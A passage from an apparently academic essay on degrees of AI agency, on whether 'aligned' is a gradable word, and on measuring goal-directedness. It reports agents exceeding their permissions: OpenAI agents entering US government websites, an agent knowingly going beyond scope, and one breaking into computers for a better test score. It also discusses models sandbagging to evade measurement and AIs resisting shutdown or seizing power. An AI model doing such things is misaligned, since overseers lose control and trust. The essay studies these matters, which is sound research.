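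All four lists include the pursuit of goals and some form of independence. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds a similar overlap between recent frameworks, where one list's "independent execution" resembles another's "directness of impact". But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists were not developed independently. Dung takes the definitions of efficacy and planning from Chan and colleagues, and the two later papers cite the earlier work.

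### Why profiles do not always rank systems

Comparing the agency of two systems is easy if they differ on only one dimension. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary an AI system's autonomy but not its efficacy, generality or goal complexity, so more autonomy means more agency. When several dimensions vary at once, Dung's rule is that system A has more agency than system B if A is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

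This gives a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Of the six pairs formed by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, the rule ranks three. Claude is above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car is above AlphaGo. The rule doesn't rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but Claude has more generality. Dung would say that each has more agency in some respects and that there may be no further question about which has more overall.

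Which system has more agency overall depends on how much each dimension counts. With equal weights, Claude's total is 3 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 13 and the car's is 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14, so the car has more agency. If generality counts three times as much as each of the others, Claude's total is 3 + 3 + 4 + 9 = 19 and the car's is 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 18, so Claude has more. If generality has weight w and the others have weight 1, the totals are 10 + 3w for Claude and 12 + 2w for the car. They tie at w = 2, and Claude is ahead for any larger weight.

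The idea of agency doesn't seem to determine whether w should be 1 or 3. Someone worried about injured pedestrians has reason to weight efficacy heavily, and someone worried about jobs has reason to weight generality heavily. These are good reasons for a weighting, but they concern what we care about, not how much agency a system has.

Even adding the levels up is questionable, because they are ranks, not measured quantities. Nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 of generality is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. If the step from 2 to 3 were worth three points and all other steps one point, Claude would score 15 and the car 14 with equal weights. The rankings that Dung's rule does give are much safer, because they hold under any positive weights and any spacing of the levels that keeps their order.

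A profile with several dimensions contains no single amount of agency, which is a problem for the proportional view, on which an alignment verdict's importance is proportional to the system's agency. Defenders of that view need either to justify a set of weights for the dimensions or to give a separate verdict for each one. The threshold view has a similar problem, but it could avoid weights by setting a minimum on each dimension. Boddy and Joseph's proposed legal ceilings on agency could likewise set a maximum on each dimension.

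### The six test systems

The next table places the six test systems on Dung's dimensions. The levels are illustrative and based on Dung's definitions; no one has measured them.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal at most | Minimal | High, in one room | None | None |
| Chess engine (AlphaZero) | High, within chess | Minimal | Low | High, within chess | None |
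| Sheepdog | Minimal, perhaps high | High | High | Minimal or more | Perhaps some |
| Language model that only answers prompts | Minimal | None | None | Minimal, within a conversation | Disputed |
| Language model agent | Minimal, perhaps high | Minimal or more | Low, or higher with less supervision | Well above minimal | Disputed |
| Company | High | High | High, through its members | High | High, if it has beliefs of its own |

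The thermostat's efficacy follows from the definition, though it looks absurd, because the device changes the physical world without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme similarly gives constrained impact in a physical environment a 3, which is also Claude's score with tools. If we grant the thermostat a minimal goal, it and the prompt-answering model can't be ranked, because the model is better at planning but the thermostat starts by itself and acts directly. Most people would be sure that the model has more agency, which suggests that they give planning a lot of weight or don't consider flipping a switch much of an achievement.

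Dung wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it and that language models, unless augmented, only produce text. These remarks now fit only language models that just answer prompts, and augmented models are now common. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, report that Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat interface. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) describes agents that take tangible actions for their users and have more autonomy and memory. Agents can also act where nobody wants them to. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI acknowledged that some of its agents got into the websites of two US government bodies, the Commerce Department and the financial markets regulator.

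An agent of this kind usually still needs someone to give it a task, but it can then work through many steps without another prompt. Its scaffold can carry notes from one task to the next. It is debatable whether these notes amount to new preferences like those Dung's cats acquire, so it is unclear whether the agent has high autonomy. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) say that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

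The correction also matters for safety. Dung argued that a system that depends on prompts and human helpers could not keep amassing resources against people's wishes, because the helpers could stop once they noticed. This argument is much less reassuring for an agent that has its own tools. Dung foresaw the change, warning that systems without autonomy and efficacy might find ways to acquire them.

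### Are the dimensions independent?

If two dimensions largely measured the same thing, a profile would count it twice. There is some reason to worry about this. In Dung's account, learning is necessary both for high autonomy and for any planning at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that better reasoning may raise a system's autonomy and its goal complexity together, and that memory lets it pursue goals over longer periods.

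Dung replies that the dimensions other than goal-directedness are conceptually independent, so a system could score high on any one of them and low on the rest. Similarly, tall people tend to be heavier, but we still need both height and weight to describe them. The dimensions also vary separately in the test systems. AlphaZero plans deeply, but only within a game that someone else has to start, while a bacterium acts without being prompted but does no planning.

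The reply works for profiles but not for weighted totals. If autonomy and planning both rise with learning, a total that includes both gives learning extra weight, even if no one intended it. Dung's rule for ranking systems doesn't have this problem, because counting a dimension twice never changes which system is at least as high on every dimension.

### Agency, capability and permission

Another worry is that some dimensions measure a system's capability rather than its agency. Generality is the clearest example. Someone who has mastered six trades is more versatile than someone who has mastered one, but hardly more of an agent. Planning may have the same problem, since Dung expects its higher levels to go with general intelligence. Dung answers that agency and intelligence must be different because bacteria have a little agency and no intelligence. This shows that the two differ at the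 bottom of the scale, but the higher levels of planning could still partly measure intelligence.

Boddy and Joseph take the worry more seriously. They complain that standard tests of AI agents conflate intelligence with agency by measuring reasoning, tool choice and task completion. They chose their three dimensions to avoid this, but succeed only in part. They describe independent operation as making *reasonable* assumptions from context, and goal persistence as adapting one's strategy when it fails, and a stupid system would be bad at both. It may be impossible to remove capability entirely, because a system can be better or worse at using information to pursue a goal.

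Autonomy and efficacy raise a different problem because they depend on what people allow an agent to do. According to Lassiter and Bent, Feng and colleagues argue that designers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who has to invoke the agent each time to an observer who can only read its logs. An owner could move the same model from one end of this scale to the other by changing its permissions. In ordinary talk, something can lack agency for internal or external reasons. An entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong gives the examples of a rock, which has no goals, and a child who has no freedom to act.

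Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, and they suggest reappraising agents for each deployment. This is sensible for oversight, since a model that can send payments needs more watching than one that can't. It works less well for judging what a system aims at. A sheepdog shut in a kennel loses most of its efficacy but still wants the same things. Anyone who uses profiles to interpret alignment verdicts should therefore record what a system is disposed to pursue separately from what it can do in its current deployment.

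### Is the list arbitrary?

Researchers have proposed many other lists of dimensions. Lassiter and Bent organise their survey around environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, uses intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation (roughly, where the boundaries of action lie). Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, collected terms from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research and reduced them to eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence.

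Dung defends the choice of five dimensions as useful because the list applies to both evolved and artificial systems, stays close to how researchers already use the word "agency", and describes differences that a yes-or-no account would miss. Dung leaves open whether this usefulness is evidence that the list captures what agency really is, or is all we should ask of the list. If usefulness is all we should ask, several lists could be equally good for different purposes, and the differences in the comparison table would not be a problem.

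Crook replies to the charge that the list of dimensions is arbitrary by arguing that a different list would support the same conclusion about systems that recommend videos. People recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-started movement, visible goals and continuity over time. A growling dog in the path has all of these, so a runner slows down. A recommender system has no body and acts only in response to its users, but it learns, adapts and pursues its objective effectively. Crook thinks that people are therefore less wary of it and watch for longer than they would want to on reflection. This explanation depends on the system lacking features by which people recognise agents while having other features of agency, and Crook expects other reasonable lists to show the same mismatch. Crook admits that there is only suggestive evidence that failing to recognise the system as an agent contributes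 to the harm.

The choice of list matters more when we rank systems. If we dropped generality from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list, the Waymo car would equal Claude on one of the three remaining dimensions and be higher on the other two, so it would definitely have more agency. Adding a dimension can undo such a ranking but cannot reverse it. If each system is higher than the other on at least one dimension, the pair stays unranked however many dimensions we add. We therefore could not determine whether the sheepdog or the language model agent has more agency by using a longer list. We can be more confident that a language model agent has more agency than the same model without its scaffold, because the scaffold adds ways of acting and, on most lists, does not lower the model on any dimension.

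## Whether the word "aligned" admits of degrees

Researchers describe some systems as more aligned than others, but they also call systems simply aligned or misaligned. It isn't obvious how these two uses are related. For example, a slightly bent rod is straighter than a very bent one, but it is not straight.

Linguists call an adjective gradable if things can have the property it describes to a greater or lesser extent. "Tall", "full" and "straight" are gradable, but "extinct" is not, since it makes no sense to call dinosaurs more extinct than dodos. "Aligned" is clearly gradable, but that doesn't settle how aligned a system must be to count as "aligned".

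### Scales and standards

A gradable adjective places things on a scale, according to Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005). The scale is an ordered set of degrees, such as heights or costs, with or without end points.

| Scale | Lowest degree | Highest degree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | tall (opposite: short) |
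| Closed at the bottom | Yes | No | bent (opposite: straight) |
| Closed at the top | No | Yes | pure (opposite: impure) |
| Closed at both ends | Yes | Yes | full (opposite: empty) |

Opposites share a scale but run along it in opposite directions, so the lowest degree of bend is also the highest degree of straightness.

The plain adjective also needs a standard, which determines the degree a thing must have for the word to be true of it. Kennedy and McNally distinguish three kinds:

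- A relative standard depends on what we are comparing the thing with. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission, but expensive compared with other things called Pathfinder, such as mountain bikes.
- A maximum standard is the top of the scale. A glass is full only if it could not be fuller, and a rod is straight only if it has no bend.
- A minimum standard is met by anything above the bottom of the scale. A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, and a table is wet if there is any water on it.

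An adjective with a relative standard applies to something that has the property to a degree above the norm for its comparison class. A maximum standard requires the highest possible degree, and a minimum standard requires anything above the lowest. Adjectives with open scales can only have relative standards, because their scales have no end points. Other adjectives usually take an end point as their standard.

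### "Completely aligned" and "slightly misaligned"

We can often tell which standard an adjective has from the words that can modify it and from what it implies. "Completely" needs a scale with a top, so a room can be completely full but nobody is completely tall. "Full" has a maximum standard, so a half-full glass is not full, while "open" has a minimum standard, so a half-open door is open.

"Slightly" goes best with adjectives that have a minimum standard. Solt, in *Comparison to Arbitrary Standards*, counted how often "slightly", "a bit" and "a little" came before various adjectives in a large collection of American English. The rate was 11.2 per thousand uses for words like "bent" and "dirty", but only 0.5 for words like "straight" and "clean", and 1.3 for words like "tall". It was 1.0 for words like "full", even though their scales have a lowest degree. Solt concludes that "slightly"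 depends on the standard, not on the shape of the scale. Unless the speaker means slightly too tall for some purpose, "slightly tall" sounds odd because there is no exact height at which tallness begins.

"Aligned" and "misaligned" behave fairly closely like "straight" and "bent". "Completely aligned" and "slightly misaligned" are natural, whereas "slightly aligned" is strange. We would hesitate to call a partly aligned system aligned, but a partly misaligned system is misaligned. The one exception to the match is "completely misaligned", which sounds better than "completely bent". However, Kennedy and McNally note that "completely" sometimes just means "very". That seems to be its meaning here, because we can say without contradiction that one model is completely misaligned and the next one is even worse.

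The verb "align" also suggests that "aligned" has a maximum standard. Kennedy and McNally argue that an adjective formed from a verb often takes its scale from the activity the verb describes. Cutting the grass has a beginning and an end, and half-cut grass is not yet cut. Similarly, a mechanic aligning a car's wheels has finished only when the wheels are in position.

On this reading, calling a system "aligned" is strictly false if it has any misalignment. We can still say which of two systems is more aligned, just as we can say which of two bent rods is straighter. The reading also fits Task Reliability, the behavioural definition that counts any shortfall in a system's outputs as misalignment.

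### Against the comparison with "straight"

If "aligned" works like "straight", probably no AI system is aligned with anyone, and neither is any employee with an employer. We learn very little from applying a word that is false of everything. The usual defence is that people speak loosely. We call a theatre empty when a few people are in it, and Kennedy and McNally suggest that such a sentence can be strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful. This seems right about theatres, but if we always use "aligned" loosely, what we convey depends on how much misalignment we are prepared to ignore, and the meaning of the word doesn't determine how much that is.

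Comparisons raise a more direct objection. If "dry" has a maximum standard, it is contradictory to say that the glasses are drier than the plates though both are dry. But it doesn't seem contradictory to say that a new model is more aligned than the old one though both are aligned. Kennedy and McNally's own treatment of "dry" suggests an explanation. A dry glass has no water on it, but one dry region can be drier than another, so the same adjective has a maximum standard in one use and a relative standard in the other. "Very" goes with the relative use, since a region can be very dry but a glass normally can't. Similarly, "very aligned" sounds odd when said of wheels and fairly natural when said of colleagues or AI models. Speakers may disagree about how these sentences sound, but the examples suggest that "aligned" behaves less like "straight" when people apply it to AI.

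Solt describes another kind of standard that may fit better, a functional standard, which depends on what a situation requires. If three boards are the right length for a job, calling a fourth "long" means that it is too long for the job, however it compares with boards in general. By analogy, a system would be aligned if it matched its principal's aims as closely as its job required. A spelling corrector could then be aligned despite ignoring almost everything its user values, whereas an agent that orders drugs for a hospital would have to meet a much higher standard. A "slightly misaligned" system would fall slightly short of what its job requires.

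People can also say "well aligned" to allow for some flaws. Kennedy and McNally argue that "well" turns an adjective with a closed scale into one with an open scale and a relative standard. This is why "very well aligned" is fine but "completely well aligned" is not. In their example, a foreman can say that the hay is well loaded so far when the loading is unfinished. Similarly, someone can call a system well aligned without implying that it is strictly aligned.

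All these readings apply only to things that have a place on the scale. We can infer from "the table isn't dry" that the table is wet, but the number seven is neither wet nor dry. Similarly, a brick is neither aligned nor misaligned in the motivational sense, because it has no aims to compare with ours.

### Aligned in every respect

So far we have treated alignment as one quantity, but a system can match its principal's wishes in some respects and not in others. Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* discusses words like "healthy", which involve many dimensions. Being healthy tends to mean being healthy in every respect, while being sick tends to mean being sick in at least one.

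The word "except" can help test whether an adjective has to hold in every respect or in only one, because it goes with claims about everything and not with claims about something. We can say that everyone arrived except Mary, but not that someone arrived except Mary. Likewise, we can say that Mary is healthy except for high cholesterol, but it is odd to say that she is sick except for normal cholesterol. Sassoon examined 1,300 real examples with eight pairs of opposites and found that the positive words mostly had to hold in every respect, while the negative words mostly had to hold in only one.

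"Aligned" seems to follow this pattern. "The chatbot is aligned except for its habit of flattering users" sounds natural, while "The chatbot is misaligned except for its honesty" sounds strange. If so, a serious failure in one respect is enough for a system to count as "misaligned", however well it does in other respects.

Sassoon points out that a neighbourhood can be safe in every respect even if robberies occasionally happen there, provided they are rare enough for it to count as safe from robbery. Each dimension has its own standard, which may be below the maximum. This also explains how one fruit can look familiar and another more familiar, although "familiar" tends to require familiarity in every respect. "Aligned", as people use it of AI, seems best understood in the same way, as requiring a system to meet the standard in every respect but not to be perfect. This explains why one bad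 failure is enough to stop a system from counting as aligned, and why two aligned systems can still differ in how aligned they are.

Comparisons become harder, however, because we can combine the dimensions in several ways. Suppose we score two systems from 0 to 1 on honesty, obedience and avoiding harm.

| | Honesty | Obedience | Avoiding harm | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.512 |
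| System B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

B is more aligned if we add the scores, and A is more aligned if we multiply them. Sassoon notes that multiplication suits "healthy", because a single life-threatening disease is enough to ruin a person's health, while addition suits traits like optimism. We could also count the respects in which a system reaches a pass mark. If the mark is 0.7, A passes in three respects and B in two, but if it is 0.9, B passes in two and A in none. "More aligned" has a definite meaning only once we have chosen a method, unless one system is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one.

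### Whether a near miss is nearly as good

We can't tell from the meaning of "aligned" how much a small misalignment matters. A nearly straight shelf holds books about as well as a straight one, but a nearly correct key may not open the door at all. Arguments about partly aligned AI often conflate three separate claims, that alignment has degrees, that being nearly aligned is nearly as good as being aligned, and that developers can get closer step by step. A key's shape can be more or less wrong, and a locksmith can file it until it fits, even though it is useless until then. If a wrong key destroyed the lock, filing it step by step would no longer help.

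Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that alignment has degrees. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment doesn't have to be perfect for the long-term outcome to be excellent, and that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they deny that a mostly aligned superintelligence would produce a mostly good outcome, because an AI might behave well 95 percent of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good future for humanity.

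One argument for this is the value fragility thesis, which holds that if a powerful system optimises very hard for slightly wrong values, the future will contain almost nothing that people care about. To see how this could happen, suppose 100 units of resources are divided between two goods, and the value of the result is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that optimises for only one of the goods, and can move just 10 units to it from the other, gives 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4 percent. If the same AI can move everything, the result is 100 × 0 = 0. Its values are equally wrong in both cases, but its greater power in the second raises the loss from 4 percent to 100 percent.

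The result depends on multiplying the two amounts. If they were added instead, every division would have a value of 100, and the AI's error would not reduce it. Fragility is therefore more plausible if a good future is like health, which a single failure can ruin, than if it is like a collection of separate benefits.

### Error tolerance in systems that follow instructions

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith largely accepts value fragility for systems that pursue long-term outcomes, except those that give real weight to exactly the right values alongside others. But he argues that developers don't need an AI they would trust to optimise the whole future without correction. They can aim instead for one that follows instructions safely, meaning it doesn't resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue.

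Carlsmith thinks this aim tolerates more error because it depends on how a system judges possible actions, not on how good its favourite future would be. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. Carlsmith compares this to recognising pictures of cats. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make some mistakes that no human would make. Asking for the most catlike image possible would be much more demanding, because a search for extremes would exploit any flaw in the system's concept of a cat.

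Carlsmith also describes an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. How dangerous this is depends on whether the AI meets those cases and what it does in them. Honest people may also disagree about far-fetched examples, and we can still trust them. A strange concept makes behaviour harder to predict, but it doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe.

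This is a good reply to anyone who infers disaster just because a system's values are not exactly right. It is less decisive against Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept in principle that values could be slightly off but doubt that current methods can get them close enough. Carlsmith also admits that an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without lying, and that a rule against some action may have too little weight to restrain the AI, or so much that the AI becomes uselessly cautious. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, looks like a case of too little weight. Carlsmith thinks that relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to refuse power might work but is extremely dangerous.

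People who work on alignment also disagree about which of these aims counts as alignment. Some would call a system aligned if it helps a person work faster and does nothing more dangerous than the person would have done alone, and better aligned if it also tries to bring about what the person would want on reflection. Others hold that alignment concerns values, so a merely safe and helpful system is not aligned at all. The broader usage fits common sense, since an exact copy of your mind would surely be aligned with you even though it would be no wiser or kinder than you are. But if the copy became vastly more powerful, you might be less confident that it would still want what you want. A system may therefore count as aligned only up to a certain level of power.

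### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that complete alignment is impossible even in principle for AI with general intelligence. Minai proposes a lower standard modelled on "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers settle for choices that are good enough. An agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it would find its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, even if not ideal. Minai holds that we should expect no more of such an agent than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

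Minai argues partly that humans have no single set of values for an AI to match. He also sees a conflict between safety and usefulness. Even a robot waiter would need to act without constant guidance, invent solutions and keep learning, or it would be helpless whenever something unexpected happened. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey, and what it learned could weaken the values it started with.

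The point about values is a strong objection to perfect alignment with everyone, but not to perfect alignment with one person on one task. The conflict between safety and usefulness is less convincing as an argument about what is possible in principle, because it shows only that a capable agent could disobey, not that it would want to. Minai also points out that an agent's values may change as it learns, which is a better reason to doubt that alignment would last.

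Bounded alignment is a practical standard, since a system that people might actually build could count as "aligned" under it. However, it depends only on how often behaviour is acceptable and to how many people, not on how bad the exceptions are. An agent that handled a million requests well and then shut down a hospital's power supply would seem to qualify. For powerful systems, the definition needs a separate limit on the harm any single failure can do.

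### Getting closer step by step

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems that follow instructions about as reliably as chatbots did when he wrote his essay could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Minai suggests teaching values in stages as an agent's abilities grow, as people house-train a puppy while its choices are still simple. Both proposals assume that what works at one stage will mostly carry over to the next.

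Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, whether progress is fast or slow. Researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but those AIs will differ in many important ways from the first ones powerful enough to make a failure irreversible. They think the field understands its systems too poorly to foresee all the differences, and nobody can safely test the powerful AIs in advance. Carlsmith answers that AI systems already keep much of their good behaviour in situations unlike their training. This is evidence for gradual improvement, but it comes from systems whose failures people could survive and correct.

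Steady progress in alignment does not necessarily make AI safer overall. If developers halve a model's rate of serious harm per task but give it ten times as many tasks, they should expect five times as many serious incidents.

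## Degree of alignment and degree of agency told apart

A low count of serious incidents can also be misleading, since a system may do little harm either because its aims are good or because it hardly pursues any aims.

Consider four employees. The first wants what the firm wants and works hard for it. The second has been diverting the firm's money for years. The third means well but never finishes anything, and the fourth resents the firm but has never got round to doing anything about it. An auditor who looks only for deliberate damage will clear everyone except the second. AI systems can differ in the same two ways:

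| | Aims that fit the principal's | Aims that conflict with the principal's |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agency | An agent that works on a program for hours, repairs it and stays within its permissions | An agent that breaks into other computers to get a better test score |
| Weak agency | An agent that sets out to repair the program, loses track and stops | A model that writes that it would like to sabotage the program, then drops the idea in its next reply |

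If we grant that a thermostat has a minimal goal, a working one belongs in the bottom-left cell. One with its wires reversed, which heats a room that is already too warm, would go in the bottom-right cell. Both agency and fit come in degrees, so many real systems will fall between the four cells.

It matters which cell a harmless system is in, because developers keep making systems better at pursuing goals. With more memory and better tools, the well-meaning agent that loses track becomes useful, and the half-hearted saboteur becomes dangerous. We could not have distinguished the two by their past records. If value fragility holds, a small error in a strong agent's aims could do more damage than a large error in a weak one's.

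We would therefore like to measure degree of alignment and degree of agency separately. Most attempts have focused on goal-directedness, the dimension of agency that Dung treats as a precondition for the others.

### A mouse and some cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness based on Dennett's intentional stance. On their account, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is trying to achieve that goal. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy is a measure of randomness.

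Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese either to its left or to its right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Describe what causes what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together settle whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a goal to test, in the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
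3. For every level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. In this example, the result is a family of imaginary mice, each of which heads for the cheese with some fixed probability.
4. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. The score for a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. The best predictor has a probability of 0.8, and its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
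5. Subtract the score for pure guessing, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random gets 0. Without the third step, only perfect agents would count as having goals, even though a clumsy mouse can still be trying to get the cheese.

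MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has some desirable properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. But the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, because a system's behavior in a longer task gives more evidence of its goal. A score of 0.69, the highest possible for this mouse, would be poor for a mouse in a large maze.

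A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since its failure is no more accidental than the other mouse's success. They mention that one could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. We need the negative scores to judge alignment, because without them a system that perfectly serves a goal gets the same score as one that perfectly sabotages it.

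### The principal's goal and any goal at all

So far we have tested one goal that we chose in advance. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for cases where we don't know a system's goal, in which we compute a score for each of a set of candidate goals and keep the highest. The difference between the two versions is close to the difference between alignment and agency.

Suppose that we want the mouse to get the cheese, and that the candidate goals are getting the cheese, avoiding it, ending up on the left and ending up on the right. The same calculation gives these results for four mice, with the minus sign added in the first column:

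| Mouse | Towards our goal, the cheese | Towards the best-fitting candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always runs away from it | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

The last two mice each get the cheese half the time, so they look equally useless to us. Only the second column shows that one of them is pursuing something else as consistently as a mouse can, while the other isn't pursuing anything. If our goal is on the list, the second score is always at least as large as the absolute value of the first, so nothing can be strongly directed towards our goal but only weakly directed towards goals in general.

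MacDermott and colleagues compared the two versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. When they made the agent choose at random more and more often, both scores fell towards zero. They then kept the agent's behaviour optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. Its score for the official goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as it would if its goal were to reach those squares in particular.

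That result also shows a weakness of the second version, which can find a goal narrower than the one the agent was built for. In the extreme case, if we included goals about the system's own actions, such as "output exactly this text", every system that behaves predictably would get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model for goals about its own output would not be very insightful. But if we leave out the goal that a system is really pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. "Any goal at all" therefore has to mean any goal on a sensible list, and a low score shows only that we have found no evidence of a goal.

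The method also has practical limits. It requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, which is easy in a small grid but may be infeasible in a large one. The score also depends on the situations a system happens to meet, so two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places.

### Allowing for what a system can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try as hard as any other and still get a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

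goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

A goal-directedness score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 17 cm, and it manages 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring, and could manage 16.5 cm at best, would score 1 for the same towers.

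It is difficult to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones, tested the model on those separately, and used the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully. All the tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10 percent, so measuring more than once helped. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, with a 20 percent chance that any action would go wrong and a 20 percent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of these.

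They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

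The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than the other models at combining planning with building, so their scores were lower. The models' order stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

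These models are now old, and stacking up to five blocks is much simpler than the work people give agents. The method is of more lasting interest, but it has two limits that matter for alignment. First, it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might not be trying hard, or it might be strongly pursuing brevity, so a low score could put it in either row of the two-by-two table.

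Second, a model can score high and still be poorly aligned. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is fine to make money, but not by fraud. The models in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face would presumably have scored well on this measure, since they pursued their benchmark goal even past their operators' limits. Their principals wanted a good result within certain limits, and the goal in the prompt was only part of what they wanted.

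The method could also miss a model that held back on every task. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. If a model put equally little effort into both, we would underestimate its abilities and conclude that it was using them fully.

### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It begins with problem cases based on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so we can't tell a searching mouse from an aimless one. If a stone replaces the mouse, it can't move, so the best it can do is the same as the worst. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

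These cases seem less damaging than they first appear. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is 0 whenever a system can't affect the outcome, and 0 means a lack of evidence. Similarly, we can't find out whether someone is honest by watching them when they have nobody to lie to, but that doesn't make honesty a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that correcting for capability might resolve the cases of the stone and the black hole.

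Their objection about the exact content of a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. All these goals would produce the same run across the grid, and we could keep drawing finer distinctions between them forever. This is a serious problem for alignment, because a system that passes every test of honesty may care only about Carlsmith's "schmonesty". More varied tests, such as offering the mouse a different food, can rule out some of the possible goals but never all of them.

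Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the standard method considers one agent at a time. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be reasoning about the second too. The methods they discuss for such cases quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. This makes measurement difficult among interacting AI agents, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

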